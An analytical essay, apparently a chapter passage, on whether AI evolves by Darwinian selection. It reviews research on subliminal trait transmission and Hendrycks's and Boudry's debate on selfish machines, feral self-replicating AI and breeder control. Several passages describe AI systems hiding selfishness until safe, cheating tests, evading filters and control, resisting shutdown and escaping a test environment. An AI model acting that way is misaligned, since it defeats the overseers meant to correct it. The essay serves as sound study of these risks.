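An agent's values may also drift for the worse without any competitors. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by storing memories and making their own software tools. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and some introduced security weaknesses when they made or reused tools. The problems affected agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Selecting among agents might correct this drift or make it worse, depending on whether anyone checked for safety.

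### Traits that pass on through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a disposition through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than a student of an ordinary teacher did. They reported similar results when the data were computer code or written reasoning, and when the disposition was a general tendency to misbehave.

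van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found that it varied greatly. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student of a teacher devoted to Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, against 0.06 per cent for the control. Yet students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and one model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

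The effect may also depend on how people train the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, which saves computing by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small addition to it. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it also depended on the system prompt. In one case, a student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent without it, not far above the normal 9 per cent. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits applied to the commercial models that Cloud and colleagues tested.

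Two other papers suggest the effect is broader in some ways. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models if the training questions cover a wide enough range of topics. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student may pick up a preference related to its teacher's instead of the same one. A check for only the teacher's own trait would miss that.

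The survival of values depends more on what happens over many generations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a model to prefer owls and then made a chain of ten successors. Each was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by the one before. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, its first successor in 56 per cent and the tenth in 21 per cent. If every step had lost the same proportion as the first, the tenth successor would have mentioned owls in about 0.3 per cent of answers.

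Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving models. When Vo and colleagues added one tenth-generation model's shift to the untrained model, the untrained model mentioned owls in about 19 per cent of its answers, even without the prompt. A model can therefore have a disposition that a behavioural test does not detect. But the figures come from only three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable data. Another chain ended because its teacher kept answering in words, which left too few numbers to train on.

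In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' ordinary writing to see whether seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism, would grow stronger. Most traits held steady or faded, and in one set of 270 trials only 12 showed a clear increase. The increases were also sensitive to small changes in training. In one case, the optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but almost vanished in later generations when there were 26. Models whose traits grew often wrote worse, and one eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

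A different method reliably strengthened traits. Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model, and continued from the latest version each time. Every round therefore rewarded a further step away from the original model. When they restarted from the original model each round, the traits mostly stopped growing. Shulman's superorganisms would rely on the same precaution, replacing each worker with a fresh copy from a saved state. Restarting limits how far a trait can grow, but it also discards whatever the later versions have learned unless that is passed on another way.

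### What the criterion leaves out

Muir's hens and Pilgrim's calculators were both under pressure to be productive, yet the hens stopped killing one another and the calculators stopped giving correct answers. The outcomes differed because dead hens lowered a cage's score, while cheating customers did not lower an agent's score. Selection is likely to preserve a value if the measured result gets worse without it. Otherwise the value survives only if it barely lowers that result or happens to accompany something that selection rewards. The level of selection also matters, because measuring a whole group counts the harms that members do to one another but still leaves out harms to everyone else.

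People could use this to protect what they care about, by including it in the measure or by measuring larger groups. But in all these experiments the researchers controlled the selection rule. RNA, hens and foxes could not know the rule, and Pilgrim's agents were not told about it. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents that the best-performing half would survive but observed only ten generations, and the agents could not change the rule or leave the game.

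None of these experiments tests long-run competition among agents that understand how they are being selected and can resist it. Such agents might defend their values, as a worker might turn down a promotion that would require her to lie. They might also fake the traits being selected for, or take control of the institution that sets the selection criteria.

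## Whether AI development is Darwinian

The companies that build AI systems decide which versions to copy, much as a farmer decides which hens to breed. But rivals, customers and governments also affect which systems spread, and none of them controls the outcome alone. Researchers disagree about whether this process resembles the natural selection that made wild animals selfish or the breeding that made dogs friendly.

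### The case for selfish machines

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems meet all of Lewontin's conditions. They vary, because armies and banks want different things from them. Later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy code, retrain existing models and reuse whatever worked. Some spread further than others, because more people adopt them. Systems can evolve this way without producing offspring, as web browsers have. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft's current browser is built on the same technology as Chrome.

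Hendrycks also claims that selection may become a dominant force in AI development, whatever developers intend, and that it tends to produce selfishness. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, even if the agent doesn't intend to do so. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest.

Suppose two firms use similar agents to run their affairs. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so Hendrycks expects it to perform better on the whole. Other firms will then copy it, although nobody set out to make machines dishonest. He also expects competition to favour other unwelcome traits. A system that merely seems useful may sell as well as one that is. Companies will also hesitate to switch off systems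 built into their daily operations, so systems that are hard to remove will last longer.

Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its successors taught themselves, and language models have picked up abilities that their developers didn't plan or expect. This history shows that developers will give up understanding for performance, but not that the resulting systems are more selfish.

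Natural selection has also produced kindness, and Hendrycks considers whether it might do so in AI systems. Animals help their relatives, return favours, protect their reputations and cooperate within groups that compete with other groups. He expects these mechanisms to make AI systems kinder to one another than to people. The systems would have no human relatives, and once they could do everything better than people, they would gain little by trading favours with us. Moral reasoning could protect us only if there are moral truths, those truths favour humans, and the systems act on them. A system that aimed to maximise pleasure, for example, might decide that humans take up too much space and energy.

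Dogs, like AI systems, aren't related to people, and few dogs have much to trade. They are friendly because people bred the friendly ones. Hendrycks's survey of altruism leaves out selective breeding, although he does propose that people deliberately shape what AI systems are rewarded for.

### Degrees of Darwinism

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately parents pass on their traits, whether small changes in a trait have small effects on success, and whether success depends on an individual's own traits or on luck. Wild rabbits are close to the standard case. Marginal cases include an empire that grows without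 having offspring and a computer virus that copies itself without variation.

AI development differs from biological evolution partly in where new variants come from. Living things change mainly through small mutations and the reshuffling of genes, whereas engineers have some idea what a change will do and can replace a whole design at once. Developers also borrow from their competitors, especially when a company publishes its models, so one system may have dozens of ancestors. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way.

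Tangled lineages are less reassuring than they seem, though, because borrowing between lineages can make a population adapt faster. Open Forum notes that bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by copying genes from quite different lineages, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. It says an AI system might similarly work out what it needs to survive, then find the code and add it.

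Boudry and Friederich's main objection concerns who does the selecting. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems will evolve, but then predicts selfishness, which we should expect only when selection is blind. In an appendix, Hendrycks defends ignoring the distinction between blind selection and breeding on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it makes all the difference to a prediction about character. They are right, because Lewontin's conditions hold for both wolves and spaniels, whose characters differ.

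Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control of reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated by this test when Boudry and Friederich wrote, since people decided which systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. But domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

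An AI system that understood that developers discard selfish systems could hide its selfishness until it was safe to act, much as a clever animal might subvert its own breeding. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so this can't explain how selfishness arises. For natural selection to explain it, hidden selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. Ofria's self-copying programs are a good reason, since they evolved to look slow during his tests without any motive to deceive him. His programs ran in a far simpler environment, but he had far more control over it than any company has over its market.

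Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, and the copies varied, the systems would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. Blind selection would then take over. After many generations of competing for money and computing power, such systems might well seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

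They also consider systems that redesign themselves. They argue that a very intelligent system would choose its own improvements, so its evolution would be no more blind than selective breeding. They expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence grows, just as it already matters much less for people and livestock. They are in effect predicting the transition beyond Darwinian evolution, but this gives little reason to expect human values to survive it. A system that sets its own criteria is free of its breeders' control as well as of blind selection. If there were several such systems, they might still be subject to selection, because each would have to keep up with the others, just as companies that plan ahead can still be ruined by competition.

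### Buyers as breeders

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not make technology more dangerous. Airlines have competed for passengers for decades while flying became much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive legal settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Some critics of nuclear power expected competition to erode safety there, but nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy. Regulators in both industries set strict standards, so companies could not gain much by ignoring them.

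AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. A nuclear engineer can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system might cause harm in ways nobody has listed. AI engineers also understand their systems less well than nuclear engineers understand reactors. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with many uses will face many kinds of test, and that farmers bred animals and crops successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But breeding sometimes had unexpected harmful results, such as a new potato variety that turned out to be poisonous.

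The aviation comparison has a more basic weakness. Airline passengers want to survive the flight, so they mostly buy what is good for them. But a company that buys an AI system to negotiate with its customers will prefer one that gets the company better terms. The customers' interests affect that choice only if the customers complain, leave or sue. People may also buy things that are bad for them. Hendrycks worries that AI companions could weaken real relationships, and that very helpful systems could leave people unable to manage without them. Someone may prefer a companion that never disagrees with her, and not notice for years that she has stopped calling her friends.

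In these cases, selection by buyers works as breeding should. It produces systems with the traits buyers reward, and those systems need not be selfish. Human values can still lose influence, because selection depends on what people pay for, and people with more money have more effect on it. Gradual disempowerment could also happen with obedient machines, if employers kept buying systems that did people's jobs more cheaply. The domestication argument is therefore a good reply to Hendrycks's prediction about selfish machines, but it doesn't show that a domesticated machine will be good for anyone except its buyer.

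*Instrumental succession* (2026) criticizes the expectation that AI will behave like an organism, since humans evolved and AI systems are engineered. The paper nevertheless considers a gradual transfer of agency to AI, which it calls "instrumental succession" and which could happen even if people never encountered an AI that wanted power.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by Darwinian selection. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from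 an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

Tierra, a simulated world in which programs compete for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it has produced undesigned parasites, and parasites of those parasites. This is safe because the programs can't leave the simulation. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some new methods of AI development are moving in this direction. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model modify it, tests the new version, and keeps that version if it adds something useful or interesting. The changes can also make the system better at making further changes.

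Boudry replies that people wrote the tests used in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its programs have to fix software bugs and solve programming exercises, and their scores largely determine which of them have successors. None of them reproduces outside the experiment. On this evidence, the system is an example of selective breeding, even though no person writes the variants.

The two sides agree that what matters is whether an AI system can reproduce and evolve outside human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry endorses the biologists' complaint that the debate about AI risk pays too much attention to human-level intelligence, a somewhat arbitrary threshold. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals despite having no intelligence.

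They disagree about how long breeders could keep that control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that animal breeders could safely select for milk or wool because these traits did not help animals escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help AI escape human control, because humans' control of other species depends on being more intelligent than they are.

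Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer. Developers have made chess programs stronger for decades, and the best now far outplay any human, yet they are no harder to control. This shows that skill at a task doesn't bring a desire for power. But chess programs have no information about the world beyond the board, so becoming better at chess gives them no new way to escape human control. An AI agent that becomes better at programming and planning has more ways to escape if it ever has a reason to. Boudry has a good point about motives, but the biologists' argument is about ability, and chess programs provide little evidence about that.

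Boudry also rejects the claim that AI is beyond its breeders' control once a company publishes a model and anyone can modify it. Thousands of people bred dogs and crops without a central plan, and their varied tastes produced many different breeds. He thinks variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. That is a reasonable prediction about the typical system, but it is less reassuring about the exceptions, because a feral population could start from a single modified copy even if all the others were well-behaved.

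Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply in the April paper that people downstream may select for virality or the ability to evade filters, and so bring back traits that the original company had removed. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He attributes the harm to people pursuing a profit and sees no need to call the product selfish. He is right about whom to blame, but whether we call the product selfish makes no difference to a smoker's lungs, or to the values of someone whose news and friendships come from systems bred to hold her attention.

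### Precaution and the limits of testing

Boudry made a shorter version of his argument in the same journal in July, maintaining that the danger is real but overstated for now. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. They argued that because experts' estimates of the risk range as far as the collapse of society, policy should address that worst case.

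Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear energy, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and to Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent blindness from vitamin A deficiency. He accepts that a stricter version may apply to harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. The dispute then depends on how likely such harms are, a question the principle was supposed to let us set aside.

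The biologists' point about testing is stronger. Müller and colleagues argue that as systems grow more complex, people can evaluate them only by their behaviour, much as breeders once judged animals without knowing their genes. Behavioural tests often miss rare disasters. If testers run a system 10,000 times and see no catastrophic failure, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. If people then use it 100 million times a day, it could still fail about 30,000 times a day. The number could be higher if ordinary use differs from the tests.

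Boudry answers, correctly, that breeders worked this way for millennia. But a breeder who misjudged a dog had one dangerous dog and perhaps its puppies, while a company that misjudges a model may have millions of copies with the same fault before anyone discovers it.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to extend their own abilities. Boudry thinks today's language models only appear to deceive. Because they learned from human writing, they produce lies where a human character would lie, just as they produce declarations of love in a romantic story. A moth has false eyes on its wings because this deception helped its ancestors survive. By contrast, he argues, whether a language model in use fools someone has no effect on how many copies of it there will be. If anything, developers train deception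 away.

Whether training cheating away is enough depends on how often developers catch it. Suppose 5 per cent of candidate systems are inclined to cheat in tests, cheating doubles their chance of passing, and successors inherit the inclination. Systems that cheat then make up almost 10 per cent of those that pass the first round, and about 63 per cent after five rounds. If the developer catches and discards 60 per cent of these systems in every round, their share falls below 2 per cent after five rounds. The developer has to catch half of them in each round to stop their share from rising. Those that remain will also tend to be the hardest to catch.

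The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research states the general rule that imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that people must keep AI reproduction under complete central control. Boudry accepts the rule for systems that already reproduce in the wild, but he expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AI systems would hunt down feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

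A host can survive a parasite and still be much worse off, so this is a better argument that people would survive than that they would keep control of their future. One of Boudry's readers offered a better reason for hope. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. AI systems that escaped would also start out with the dispositions their developers had given them. Nobody knows how many generations of competition those dispositions would survive, and AI generations could be very short.

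In the end Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves, so he and the biologists disagree less about policy than about risk. But the biologists go much further than a ban and demand complete, central control of AI. Such control would be hard to reconcile with letting people download and modify models, and it would give whoever held it great power over which kinds of AI could exist.

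### Measuring the distance to an ecosystem

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios but point out that a regulator can't enforce it without some way to tell them apart. They would have developers check five properties of the whole system, including its memory and tools as well as the model. The table gives an illustration of how each property might look in the two scenarios:

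| Property | With a breeder in control | In an ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | People start each copy, or set limits on copying | Systems obtain computers and start copies themselves |
| Heredity | Developers choose which instructions, memories and code to carry over | Copies pass on their own changes |
| Variation | Someone tests a modified version before using it | Systems rewrite themselves and carry on running |
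| Selection | Tests, buyers and rules decide what spreads | Whatever avoids removal and gains resources spreads |
| Access to the outside world | Systems run in a closed environment | Systems can freely use websites, cloud services or robots |

No single row is enough to establish whether AI development is Darwinian. A program that copies itself perfectly can cause trouble, but it can't evolve because its copies don't differ. An agent that rewrites its own instructions isn't a population if its owner runs only one and later deletes it. Rana and Singh therefore look for a complete loop, in which copies differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates.

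One proposal would require developers of powerful agents to record each agent's ancestry, as breeders do, including its instructions, memories, tools and merged models. It would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require shutdown tests before release. These rules are more practical than demanding complete control, because an inspector could check whether a company had followed them. But they would not restrain someone who secretly modified a published model, and that person is also the most likely to release one deliberately.

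### Who chooses the successors now

The most useful description of present practice separates the system that writes a successor from the people who decide whether to run it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes this distinction in its model of AI evolution, an endlessly branching tree in which each program can propose several successors that may differ greatly from it. In the model, people can't influence how likely a program is to propose any given successor. But they still control the computers, so they can set each program's fitness, which determines how many descendants it has.

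AI systems already propose some of the changes in AI development. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model writes each new version, although people chose the tests that each version has to pass. The abstract in The Living Library also lists evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, AI systems that write code for robots and software, and agents that reward themselves.

AI systems have a smaller role in choosing which systems to keep than in writing them, because a company can let an AI system write a successor and still decide for itself whether to use it. In terms of the Price equation, AI systems now affect the transmission term, while people still largely determine the selection term. The two terms are not fully separate, though, because an agent that rewards itself already does some of its own judging. If AI systems also took over the tests that determine which systems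 survive, people could keep the formal right to choose while knowing less and less about what they were choosing.

People have also had trouble controlling what their systems do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which a reader of Boudry's essay took as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed. The incident is better evidence of weak containment than of evolution in the wild, because a bull that breaks through a fence is still domesticated if the farmer gets it back and decides whether it will breed. But feral populations begin with escapes, and Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to.

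Present practice therefore fits the breeder scenario, with many competing breeders, some of whom now let AI models suggest how to develop the next ones. Companies choose which models to train and release, buyers choose which to pay for, and governments can forbid some of them. Hendrycks is right that competition limits what each company can choose, and a developer that selected for honesty might lose its customers if its models performed much worse as a result. But that pressure comes from what other people want, so people can change it through laws, standards and their own purchases, which they could not do with a population of AIs that paid for its own computers.

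The clearest sign of a shift to an ecosystem would be a lineage of AI systems that persisted after its developers had tried to remove it, with later copies harder to remove than earlier ones. A less dramatic shift could happen within companies if AI systems designed their successors, wrote the tests, judged the results and approved the release, though every copy might still run on the company's computers. The same shift could happen among customers if businesses let AI agents choose which other AI agents to hire. People would then no longer select which AI systems spread, even though no system had escaped.
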